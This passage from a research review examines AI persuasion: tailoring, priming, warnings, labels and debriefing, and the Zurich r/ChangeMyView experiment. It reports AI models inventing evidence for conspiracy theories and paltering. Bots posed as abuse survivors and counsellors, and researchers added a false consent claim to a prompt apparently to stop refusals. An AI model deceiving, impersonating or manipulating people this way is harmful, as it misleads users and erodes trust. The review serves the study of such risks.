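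The experiment that critics of tailoring cite most often seems to confirm their fear. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, matched 820 Americans with either another participant or GPT-4 for a short, three-round debate. The topics ranged from whether the penny should stay in circulation to whether colleges should consider race in admissions. In some debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

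When GPT-4 had this personal information, the people who debated it had 81.7% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated another human. Without the information, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Giving human opponents the same information did not reliably make them more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that the final version of the study, with 900 people, puts the 81.7% figure at 81.2%. The paper also quotes a success rate of 64.4%, which is the same result in another form, because odds of 64.4 to 35.6 are 1.81 to 1. This rate does not mean that GPT-4 changed the minds of 64% of the people it debated.

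Both percentages compare GPT-4 with humans, but measuring the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal details. Dividing 1.817 by 1.213 gives 1.5, so the details raised the odds by about 50%. With 150 debates in each condition, that estimate is very uncertain. The interval around the 81.7% alone runs from 26% to 161%.

Hackenburg and colleagues directly compared tailored with untailored persuasion, using far more people, and found almost no difference. They tried three methods of tailoring. The simplest gave the model the participant's starting opinion and their explanation of it. The other two used those answers, plus nine details such as age and party, to train the model or to choose among its draft replies. Averaged over all three methods, tailoring added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. No method added more than one point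 in any of the experiments.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that such findings may conflict because researchers use the personal information differently, and that personality traits or moral values might work better than age and party. Another possible reason is that participants in Salvi's experiment were randomly assigned a side to argue, so what they wrote revealed little about their beliefs, and a profile could give GPT-4 new information. In an ordinary conversation, people reveal their doubts and priorities as they talk, and the model can respond to those without a profile, which would leave the profile little to add. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and the simplest possibility is that a small experiment overestimated a small effect.

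Personal data could also help an operator choose whom to argue with. In the *Science* experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points across all participants and 15.2 points among those initially opposed. This comparison overstates the benefit of targeting because opponents had more room to move, but choosing the audience made a much bigger difference than adjusting the words.

A profile might also matter more over weeks than in a single chat. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Tailored to you*, with 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier sessions, a second group's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third group's knew nothing about them. Compared with the third group, the first two rated their chatbots as knowing them much better, but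 they felt no closer to them and accepted no more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.

The changes were mostly the same in all three groups. From one day to the next, people felt closer to the chatbot, found it more competent and were readier to take its advice. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to repeated exposure. Every group used a chatbot, so some of the rise could come from people settling into the study. In the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to take advice than the third, by 0.35 and 0.41 SD. The chatbot with a memory had no earlier sessions to draw on, so its instructions on how to personalise probably put people off. The researchers did not measure political opinions, but a chatbot might become slightly more persuasive as people trust it more each day.

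### Framing

In the *Science* experiments, moral reframing did worse than no technique at all. That result reflects how well current models carry out one kind of framing when they argue openly, and it does not show that emphasis is unimportant. Liberal framing did move readers in the experiment by Shu and colleagues. The experiment on defence spending by Wise and colleagues mixed framing with effort.

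Facts and framing are also hard to separate. A model that argues from information picks the facts that support its side and leaves out the others, which makes one aspect of the question stand out, as in the reply Maria got. A clean test would give two groups the same facts from both sides and vary only the order and emphasis. Hackenburg and colleagues compared instructions, and their fact-heavy conversations were one-sided too. Their results therefore support the claim that one-sided evidence persuades better than appeals to values, but not the broader claim that facts persuade better than framing.

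### Why writing a view may move the writer

People can also be persuaded by reasons they supply themselves. In a 1954 experiment, the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King had students give a short talk from a prepared outline while other students listened. On two of the three topics, the speakers' opinions moved further towards the position in the talk than the listeners' did. Psychologists call this self-persuasion and explain it in several ways.

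One explanation for self-persuasion is attention. A person arguing for something has to search for reasons and tends to find ones she considers good, whereas a reader can skim past arguments that do not suit her. Another explanation is consistency. Someone who has just written that standardised tests are fair may feel uncomfortable believing that they are not, and can remove the discomfort by changing the belief. People may also infer their opinions from what they do, as an observer would, and conclude from their own essay that they must agree with it. Finally, people are less suspicious of an argument that seems to be their own than of one from a stranger, which would make self-persuasion well suited to covert steering.

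These explanations predict different effects from AI writing tools. If opinions shift because of attention, sentences that people compose themselves should have more effect than ones they accept with a keystroke. If people infer their views from the finished text, accepted sentences should also have an effect, provided the writer regards them as their own. If people change their views to be consistent with what they wrote, the effect should be weaker when they feel they had no choice about what to write. We cannot tell from the co-writing experiments which explanation is right. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that writing with a slanted assistant shifted people's opinions more than reading its arguments did, but the opinions of participants who accepted none of its words shifted too.

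The evidence from conversations is mixed. In the *Science* experiments, talking with a model was more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Conversation makes people write, but it also lets the model add claims and answer objections, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of writing. Deep canvassing should benefit most from self-persuasion because it draws out people's own experiences, but it did worse than the bare instruction. Among the human persuaders in the debating study, those who relied on stories, values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

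Self-persuasion may also have reduced the effects that Salvi and colleagues measured. Their participants wrote arguments for an assigned side during the debate, which would tend to pull them towards that side and away from their opponent's. This would have happened in every condition, so it does not bias the comparison between GPT-4 and humans.

A chatbot could encourage self-persuasion with a question. *Explaining the Behavioral Influences of the Environment* (2024) gives the example of someone who walks past a gym, wonders whether to exercise more and ends up committed to doing so. Maria's chatbot might ask her what she would do with the money if her rent stopped rising. The reasons in her answer would be her own, and the question contains no checkable claim, so a researcher who counted claims would miss it. To measure the effect, researchers could give all participants the same arguments,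 then have half restate them in their own words while the other half read and rate them for the same length of time.

### Priming

Behavioural priming would be the most hidden route, because the person would not be responding to an argument. In the best-known experiment, published in 1996, John Bargh and colleagues hid words associated with old age in sentences that students had to unscramble, and the students then walked more slowly. When Doyen and colleagues repeated it in 2012 with automatic timing, the hidden words had no effect on walking speed. In a second experiment, they led some of the experimenters to expect slow walkers, and participants slowed down only in those experimenters' sessions. The experimenters had probably influenced them unintentionally.

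One failed replication does not settle whether priming works in hundreds of other studies. In *Priming Behavior*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023) pooled 862 results from 351 studies and found a moderate effect on what people did. The primes included words that name an action, such as "go", and words that only evoke an idea, such as "church". Albarracin (2022), a member of the same team, argues for treating the two kinds separately, because a word for an action gives much clearer guidance about what to do. The pooled effect was similar in size to the shifts that the chatbot experiments produce, which might make priming look like a serious candidate for explaining them.

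Pooling studies cannot correct for selective publication. If an effect does not exist, about one study in 40 will still find a statistically significant result in the expected direction. If those studies are published and the rest are not, the literature will show an effect however many studies it contains. Statistical corrections exist, but they depend on assumptions about the missing results. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) argues that Dai and colleagues' own data do not support their conclusion, and adds a challenge: "If priming is robust, show that it works in the lab." The critique appeared on a blog after two journals rejected it, which is little evidence for or against its merits. The challenge is fair because new experiments with a plan published in advance would avoid the problem of missing results.

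The political version of the claim is that trivial events sway voters. Gelman, Bullock and Sood (2026) describe how, over two decades, researchers extended it from minor influences to ones barely related to the topic, and from survey answers to behaviour. They conclude that this picture of the "manipulable voter" lacks empirical support.

A chatbot might still do something like priming. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist at Northwestern University who studies persuasion, suggests an example in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A user asks about dinner, and the chatbot mentions that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. This is not clearly priming, because the user learns something about Harris and may consciously like her more for sharing their taste.

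A chatbot study would count as evidence of priming only if it used a cue that was incidental to the conversation and gave no reason for the view in question. Suppose two groups get the same help with a budget. One group's worked example is about a tenant whose rent has gone up, and the other's is about a driver whose insurance has gone up by the same amount. A week later, an apparently unrelated organisation asks both groups to donate to a tenants' charity. The first group would have to give more and, when researchers questioned them in detail, show no sign of connecting the request with the example. The experiment would also need thousands of people, because any effect is likely to be small.

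None of the main chatbot experiments closely resembles this. The writing assistants, Fisher's partisan chatbots and the steered chatbot in the basic-income experiment all produced text about the subject that participants then rated. Velez and colleagues put economic news and conversation topics on their home page, which might have worked as a prime, but all three groups saw them, so any effect would have cancelled out. The voter study also counts against priming as an explanation for the large effects, because its models were much less persuasive without facts, and a prime does not need evidence to work.

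Some research uses "priming" in a different sense, to mean shaping the expectations that people bring to a chatbot. In 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues told people about to talk with a mental-health chatbot that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Those who believed that it cared about them rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective, although the underlying system was the same. The description was given openly, so people could consciously take it into account. An operator could exploit the same tendency by introducing a slanted chatbot as impartial, but the experiment did not test whether people who think better of a chatbot are more likely to adopt its views.

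## Whether warnings, labels and debriefing undo the effect

If a kind introduction can make people trust a chatbot more, a warning might make it less persuasive. Rules for AI products rely heavily on telling people beforehand what they are dealing with, and ethics committees rely on debriefing them afterwards. Both remedies depend on people being able to discount an influence once they know about it. Researchers have tested several times whether people can do this, with conflicting results.

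### Warnings about a writing assistant

In their second experiment with slanted autocomplete, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and told others immediately after they had finished. Neither message reduced the assistant's influence, according to *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the team because similar warnings had worked against misinformation.

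In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Naaman says that "nothing helped". Williams-Ceci says more cautiously that the messages "didn't reliably reduce" the influence. The experiment divided 1,097 people among at least four groups, so it is good evidence that a warning doesn't remove most of the effect, but weaker evidence that it doesn't remove a quarter of it.

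Self-persuasion could explain why the debriefing failed. Someone who has just written three reasons to allow fracking still has those reasons after learning that the tool was slanted. She doesn't learn from the debriefing which reasons are bad or what the other side would have said.

### Warnings about a chatbot that argues

Orchinik and Rand (2026) had much more success with a four-sentence warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They told participants that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then talked to a model that had been instructed to change their opinion, usually by arguing against it.

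In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. They answered four questions about denser building and chose whether $100 should go to an organisation that fights gentrification or one that promotes new housing. On the combined scale from 0 to 100, the warning reduced the shift by 1.81 points. In the other experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The same warning reduced the shift by 3.23 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. A version that also revealed which side the model would take reduced it by 3.50 points, which was not a reliable improvement.

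Pooling all the results, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut persuasion by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%. That figure depends on the method of averaging. They calculated a percentage for each topic and each type of warning, then combined the percentages. When they combined the results in points instead, the warnings reduced the shift by 2.06 points, and the average shift without a warning was 8.42 points, which implies a cut of about a quarter. Because the 8.42 is very imprecise, this lower figure is no better established than the 48%, but the protection is less certain than the interval alone would indicate.

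People who have just read that an AI may manipulate them might also be reluctant to admit that it changed their minds. The question about the $100 gives them a reason to answer sincerely, but it is only one of five questions. On the positive side, the warnings did not reliably lower people's trust in AI generally.

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested three warnings on 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that limits on rent increases improve the amount and quality of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 argued for the economists' view over three rounds, under instructions to be persuasive but not to invent evidence. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

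The mildest warning said that AI systems can be biased despite their developers' efforts and are "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". According to the preprint *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, this warning had almost no effect on persuasion (0.017 SD). The margin of error rules out a cut in persuasion of more than about 17%.

Persuasion fell by 23% when participants were warned that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. It fell by 28% with the strongest warning, which added facts about Sam Altman and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Republicans read that Altman had compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated to Joe Biden's campaign. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. All of this was true, but the warning was itself slanted, because each group saw only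 the facts that would put them off.

Nearly three-quarters of the persuasive effect remained even after the strongest warning. The warning also lowered trust in chatbots by 0.10 SD and willingness to use AI to challenge one's own opinions by 0.20 SD. Because the model was arguing for the mainstream economic view, the warning made people less likely to correct mistaken views. A politician could use the same kind of warning to make supporters dismiss accurate answers from chatbots.

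### Why some warnings work and others don't

| Study | What the AI did | What the warning conveyed | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Suggested text | This assistant is biased | No reliable cut |
| Orchinik and Rand | Argued | AI can have instructions to persuade | Cut by 46% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Argued | AI can be biased | No detectable cut |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Argued | This AI leans towards the other party | Cut by 23% |
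| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Argued | The same, plus its chief executive's politics | Cut by 28% |

Whether a warning is general or specific does not seem to matter much. Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked about as well as their specific one, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning failed. The reason a warning gives people to be suspicious probably matters more. Most users already know that AI is imperfect, and many chatbots have a notice saying so under the text box. A warning that someone may have set the chatbot to persuade them, or that it favours their opponents, gives them a reason to resist. The subject may matter too. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested beliefs about how the economy works, whereas Orchinik and Rand studied political attitudes and caution that their results may not extend to factual beliefs.

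People resisted by arguing. DiGiuseppe and Robison used another model to compare the transcripts and found that participants wrote more and argued more after the strongest warning, with little sign that they simply stopped listening. This may also explain why warnings failed with autocomplete. Someone using a writing assistant has no opponent to answer, because she is making her own case and the suggestions appear as she writes. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would have to appear beside the suggestions to work.

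The wording of the warning is another possible explanation. Scientific American describes the autocomplete warning as one about misinformation, which would not prepare people for suggestions that are true but one-sided. Naaman, however, recalls telling people that the AI was biased. A direct test would have some people write with a slanted assistant and others debate a slanted chatbot on the same topic, and give both groups the same warning.

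Maria's situation falls between the two. She is in a conversation and could object, but two sentences about rent in a reply about her credit card give her little to argue with. A company that hides its chatbot's slant won't warn her about it, so the warning would have to come from someone else, such as a school or a regulator, who would seldom know which way the chatbot leaned. It is therefore useful that Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked. But their participants read it just before a single conversation, and a user may have forgotten it by the eighth week.

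Longer training might have a more lasting effect. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an exercise of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model being trained. The exercise made them less susceptible to a persuasive AI, but neither their self-reported understanding of AI nor their trust in it explained the change. In three experiments on medical decisions, Vicente and Matute (*Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 2026) also found that warnings helped people avoid picking up an AI's bias.

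### Labels that identify the author as an AI

A label such as "written by AI" tells people less than a warning does, because it identifies the source without mentioning a slant. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested labels on policy messages that moved readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Readers saw a label naming an AI as the author, a label naming a human, or no label. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

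Earlier findings look less consistent, partly because the studies measured different things. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes experiments in which people rated arguments as less persuasive, or the adviser as less competent, when they knew the source was an AI. In one of these experiments, people were just as willing to use the advice despite the lower rating.

Labels have given mixed results in conversations. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o, which argued against it. They introduced the model to some participants as an AI and to others as an "expert". Confidence in the beliefs fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the others, with no significant difference between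 the labels. The deception only partly worked. In their comments afterwards, 45% of those told they were talking to an expert clearly wrote about a person, while 21% suspected an AI. Taking these suspicions into account did not change the result.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a similar design for theories about COVID-19. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 among those who believed they were talking to a human. The researchers had expected the AI to do better because people would see it as neutral, but participants saw the supposed human as more neutral. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have grown warier of chatbots and that they pay more attention to the source when their health is involved.

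The researchers removed 87 people, roughly a third of the human-label group, for doubting that their partner was human, which weakens the comparison with the AI-label group. The people removed had started with similar levels of belief, but they may have been more sceptical and harder to persuade. Because the AI-label group kept all its sceptics, the removals could account for some of the gap between the groups.

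Even if the whole gap is real, the labelled AI still changed people's beliefs. Labels may help when readers would otherwise mistake a machine for a person, but they don't help Maria, who already knows she is talking to a chatbot.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories, then correcting them

Debriefing has worked better when it corrects what the chatbot claimed. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose ratings fell between 25 and 75, so that ratings had room to rise or fall. A model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated it again.

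The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The fourth used four leading models of the time, three of which appear here. The researchers allowed the models to invent evidence, except in the version restricted to accurate arguments.

| Model | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
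| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o restricted to accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

Without the restriction, GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them. In the first experiment, people who heard the case for a theory rated the arguments as stronger than did people who heard the case against it, and their trust in AI rose slightly more. Although the average effects were similar, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far. The consent form had told everyone that the information might not be accurate, but this early disclosure evidently did not stop them from believing it.

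The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly ignored its instructions to promote the theories and argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. The standard GPT-4o followed its instructions, but telling it to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote a theory by almost two-thirds and left its debunking about as effective. This restricted version failed to promote the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often ending up arguing against it as it went through the facts. The two versions had separately recruited participants, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment, but the difference is large.

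When the restricted model did argue for a theory, it had 64% of the standard version's effect, largely by choosing true statements that suggested a false conclusion, a practice called paltering. A rule that chatbots must be accurate would therefore stop many falsehoods but allow the reply Maria got, in which both sentences were true.

Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then went through a two-stage debriefing. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. Then they talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and instructions to find and rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below.

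The experiments cannot show which of the two debriefing stages changed participants' beliefs, because everyone who needed the debriefing received both. Participants also rated the theory immediately afterwards, when they knew which answer the researchers considered correct, so they may have answered to please them. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that people in online experiments seldom do this. However, a rating on the same day cannot show whether the old belief returns later.

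### What a debriefing needs to contain

Williams-Ceci and colleagues told people that a tool was slanted, but their opinions stayed where the tool had moved them. When Costello and colleagues told people which claims were false and why, the new belief disappeared. The two experiments differ in other ways, since a conspiracy theory is usually false and an opinion on the death penalty is not, but the contrast suggests that a debriefing has to address what people read as well as admit that the study involved deception.

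For an invented fact, this means identifying it and giving the evidence against it. One-sided truths need different treatment because there is no false claim to rebut. Maria would need to hear the objection her chatbot left out. None of these experiments tested whether supplying the missing side returns people to their earlier opinion, and it could push them past it. It does no harm if people end up more sceptical than before of the claim that the moon landing was faked, but if Maria ended up more opposed to rent caps than when she started, the researchers would have steered her in the other direction.

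The correction also has to reach the person who read the original claims and address what that person read. Costello and colleagues could do this because they had every transcript and participants were still in the session. A notice on a project's website would reach few of those affected and could not address their individual conversations. People may also have repeated the claims to others before a correction arrives. To test whether participants would spread conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues had them write imaginary social media posts, so no outsider read the claims or needed a correction.

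Finally, researchers need to check that the debriefing worked. The compulsory quiz that Akbulut and colleagues used can show that participants understood what had happened to them, but someone can understand that and still hold the opinion the chatbot steered them toward. Asking participants to rate their opinion again is a better test, provided that researchers compare each person's rating with the one they gave at the start. Some people can remain well above their starting point, and need more help, even when the average is below the starting level. Researchers also need to repeat the rating some weeks later, since the one-sided conversations about social media on the platform built by Velez and colleagues were still affecting opinions after three weeks. They can carry out these checks only if they measured opinions beforehand and can contact participants again.

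## The University of Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView

In November 2024, researchers linked to the University of Zurich began testing AI persuasion on people without their knowledge or consent. They used language models to write comments for r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, and posted them from accounts that passed for ordinary people. Users of the forum post opinions they are willing to reconsider, and others argue against them. A poster who finds a comment convincing awards it a "delta". The researchers could therefore watch people argue about subjects they had chosen themselves, and the deltas provided a public record of when posters said they had changed their minds.

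### The plan and the committee's advice

The Ethics Committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan in April 2024. The experiment was one of four studies in a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation, and the only one to involve AI bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee considered it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, a university official said in Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025).

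The researchers broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments and bots, and Reddit's ban on misleading impersonation. They did not tell the forum's volunteer moderators about the study until they had finished collecting data, and Reddit says it did not know either.

The researchers have described the committee's review as an approval. They gave the moderators an approval number, 24.04.01, and later wrote on Reddit that the committee had "acknowledged that prior consent was impractical". The university emphasizes the committee's advice, which it says was not legally binding. Both accounts could be true, since a committee can accept that advance consent would spoil a study and still want participants to know as much as possible. But the researchers could not have followed the advice about the rules and still run this study, because the rules prohibited its central element. Either the committee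 did not know that, or it left the researchers to work out that they should not go ahead.

The design also changed after the review. In *META* (2025), the forum's moderators, the CMV Mod Team, write that the committee had authorised "values based arguments" and that the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned ones without consulting it again. The researchers had pointed the moderators to a provision for group applications, which lets a team apply before it has settled the details of each study. If the moderators are right, the committee had not assessed the profiling of users when the researchers began it.

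### From a post to a reply

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous draft by the researchers, describes the procedure. A model first excluded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 to answer. The researchers then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models that wrote the reply saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received another model's guesses at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, based on up to 100 of that person's earlier posts and comments. In the "community-aligned" condition, the reply came from a model that the researchers had trained to match the forum's style, using past comments that had earned deltas.

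The software generated 16 candidate replies to each post. Another model compared them in a knockout tournament, and the winning reply was posted after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours. The researchers say one of them reviewed every comment to make sure it was not harmful.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the profiling instructions, in which the researchers told the model that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so it need not worry about ethics or privacy. The users had done neither, and the researchers probably included the claim to stop the model from refusing, since developers train commercial models to be careful with personal information.

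Reddit's own systems caught 21 of the researchers' 34 initial accounts, and Reddit "shadow-banned" them within two weeks, as Ho reports in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. A shadow-banned account can still read the forum, but other users cannot see what it posts. The other 13 accounts continued, posting about 10 to 15 comments a day. The researchers called this negligible compared with the forum's daily total of about 7,000, but most of these comments went directly to a person who had asked for a reply.

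### Invented lives

Some of the experiment's accounts posed as people who did not exist. In a discussion of sexual violence against men, one wrote as a survivor of statutory rape. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes this comment, along with others written as a "Black man" critical of the Black Lives Matter movement and as someone who worked at a domestic violence shelter. The moderators also found comments written as a trauma counsellor and as a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital.

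If the researchers reviewed every comment, as they say, they approved all of these. They were checking for harmful content, and a calm, sympathetic story about abuse may not look harmful, but a real survivor might have confided in the account that posted it. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that the trauma therapist persona alone would probably have meant the study no longer counted as low-risk, because people do not share traumatic events in everyday life. She concedes that she might not have foreseen it if she had been on the committee.

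Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, examined how common such claims were. They used a language model to label 1,532 comments from an archive that Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. The model labeled 67% of the comments as making some use of identity and 65% as claiming personal experience.

The 67% includes the 43% of comments in which the AI claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession or nationality, and the 46% in which it referred to someone else's. The second category is broad enough to include a comment about whether people seek mental health diagnoses to be fashionable, because it mentioned teenagers. The 43% is therefore a better estimate of how often the AI posed as a particular kind of person. The 65% also includes comments that describe an experience without naming an identity. A language model has never had a job or a hospital stay, so if the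 labels are right, every claim the AI made to such an identity or experience was false.

The labels are probably accurate enough for a rough picture. Jaidka and Ahmed checked the identity labels in 100 cases and found no systematic errors. They relied on an earlier validation of the same labelling scheme, on similar material, for the personal experience labels. 4% of the comments cited formal training or expertise, so the AI invented experiences far more often than qualifications.

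Jaidka and Ahmed also argue that the AI's style of argument differed from that of the forum's human users, who claim authority in fewer than half of their counter-arguments. They took the human figures from earlier studies, not from replies in the same discussions. They found disagreement or correction in 93% of the AI's comments, but this means little because the forum requires every direct reply to challenge the poster's view. The archive does not show which condition a comment belonged to, and they did not test whether comments with invented experiences earned more deltas. As a result, we do not know how much the AI's many fabrications helped it persuade people.

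### The results in the draft

The draft covers 1,061 posts that the accounts had commented on by March 2025. The researchers discarded posts no longer on the forum, which left 478. They report the rates below, and the ratios are calculated from those rates for this report.

| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Ratio to human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 6.7 |
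| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 6.2 |
| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 3.3 |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% | 1 |

Profiling the posters, the most intrusive part of the design, had no detectable benefit. The researchers searched people's posting histories for their ethnicity and politics, but the personalised replies did 1.2 percentage points better than the generic ones, a difference well within chance. Tailoring also added little in the large British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Training a model on successful comments seems to have backfired, since that model's replies earned deltas about half as often as the others.

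The researchers gave different figures in comments on Reddit after the study became public. The Decoder reports a total of 1,783 AI comments and 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%. That is almost three times the human rate in the draft but below the rate for any of the three conditions. If the conditions were about equal in size, the 478 comments in the draft earned roughly 70 deltas, so the other 1,305 earned about 67, a rate of about 5%.

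The lower rate may be too low, because the total may include comments from shadow-banned accounts, which posters could not see and so could not reward. The rates in the draft may be too high, because the researchers discarded 55% of the posts after the AI had replied to them. People may be more likely to delete a post when they are tired of arguing than when they have just thanked somebody for a good point, so the remaining posts may include too many successes. The researchers do not report whether they excluded deleted posts from the human figures in the same way. If they did, much of this bias would cancel out when the AI and human rates are compared.

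### Whether the human baseline is a fair comparison

The comparison between the three AI conditions is a proper experiment because the researchers randomly assigned each post to a condition. The comparison with humans is observational, since people chose which posts to answer, when to reply and how much effort to make. Many forum comments are hasty, while the AI comments that Jaidka and Ahmed studied had a median length of 226 words, and each was chosen as the best of 16 drafts. The average across all human commenters is therefore easy to beat.

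The researchers tried to address this by comparing the AI with individual users, including "experts" who had already earned at least 30 deltas and had written at least 30 comments in the past year. The personalised replies had a higher success rate than 98% of these experts, compared with about 96% for the generic replies and 75% for the community-aligned replies. This is better evidence than the comparison with the average user. Experts could also choose subjects they knew well, which should have given them an advantage. The counting method favoured humans too, since a person's direct reply counted as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion that followed it.

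Speed may have helped the AI. Its replies typically appeared about 15 minutes after the post, when the poster was likely to be reading and few others had answered. The researchers write that their results hold when they account for timing, but they give no figures.

The fabrications are harder to adjust for. The AI could invent a suitable life story for any subject, while a human who wanted to argue from experience needed to have had the experience or be willing to lie about it, and the human commenters were mostly arguing as themselves. The experiment therefore does not show how well the AI would have done with honest arguments. Its success is still plausible, because AI models also out-argued champion debaters in an experiment on people who had agreed to take part.

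Nobody has formally reviewed or replicated any of these results. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which left them less room to pick a flattering analysis afterwards, but the draft is only an extended abstract and omits much that a reviewer would ask for. Dominique Sprumont, who heads the research ethics commission of the Swiss canton of Vaud, told Swissinfo that the study's scientific quality was "more than dubious".

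### What a delta measures

A delta records that a poster credited a comment, but the poster may have abandoned the original opinion or accepted only one small qualification to it. In the draft's example, someone who favoured higher pay for teachers of subjects with staff shortages gave a delta for "factors that I previously ignored". A delta doesn't measure how far an opinion moved, so we cannot convert it into the SDs or percentage points that other studies use. It also doesn't show what the person thought a week later. The many readers who did not start a discussion can award a delta for their own change of mind only if they join in, and the researchers did not measure their views.

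The researchers also had no comparison group, because every eligible post received an AI comment in one of the three conditions. If a poster gave the AI a delta for pointing out that unequal pay would cause resentment among teachers, another user might otherwise have earned it by making the same point ten minutes later. A 17% success rate may therefore include posters who would have changed their minds without the AI. To measure the AI's effect, the researchers would have had to leave some posts alone at random and count how many of those posters changed their minds anyway.

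People who post on r/ChangeMyView also differ from most chatbot users because they have asked for the other side of the argument and know that every direct reply will oppose them. The researchers concealed who was arguing and invented reasons to trust the speaker, but the direction of the argument was obvious. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to cases like Maria's, in which the slant itself was hidden, and better evidence of what fake accounts could do on a forum.

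The researchers also wrote that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments", and took this as a sign that networks of bots could blend into online communities. But the forum's rules may have discouraged users from voicing suspicions. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that Rule 3 did not prevent people from discussing the fake accounts under that announcement. Reddit had also hidden most of the accounts within two weeks, so the bots as a group did not blend in very well.

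### Notice, complaint and disclosure

According to Jaidka and Ahmed, the researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025. They presented the message as a disclosure step in an approved study, and attached the draft and a list of accounts. They acknowledged and apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but said the subject was important enough to justify "disobeying the rules".

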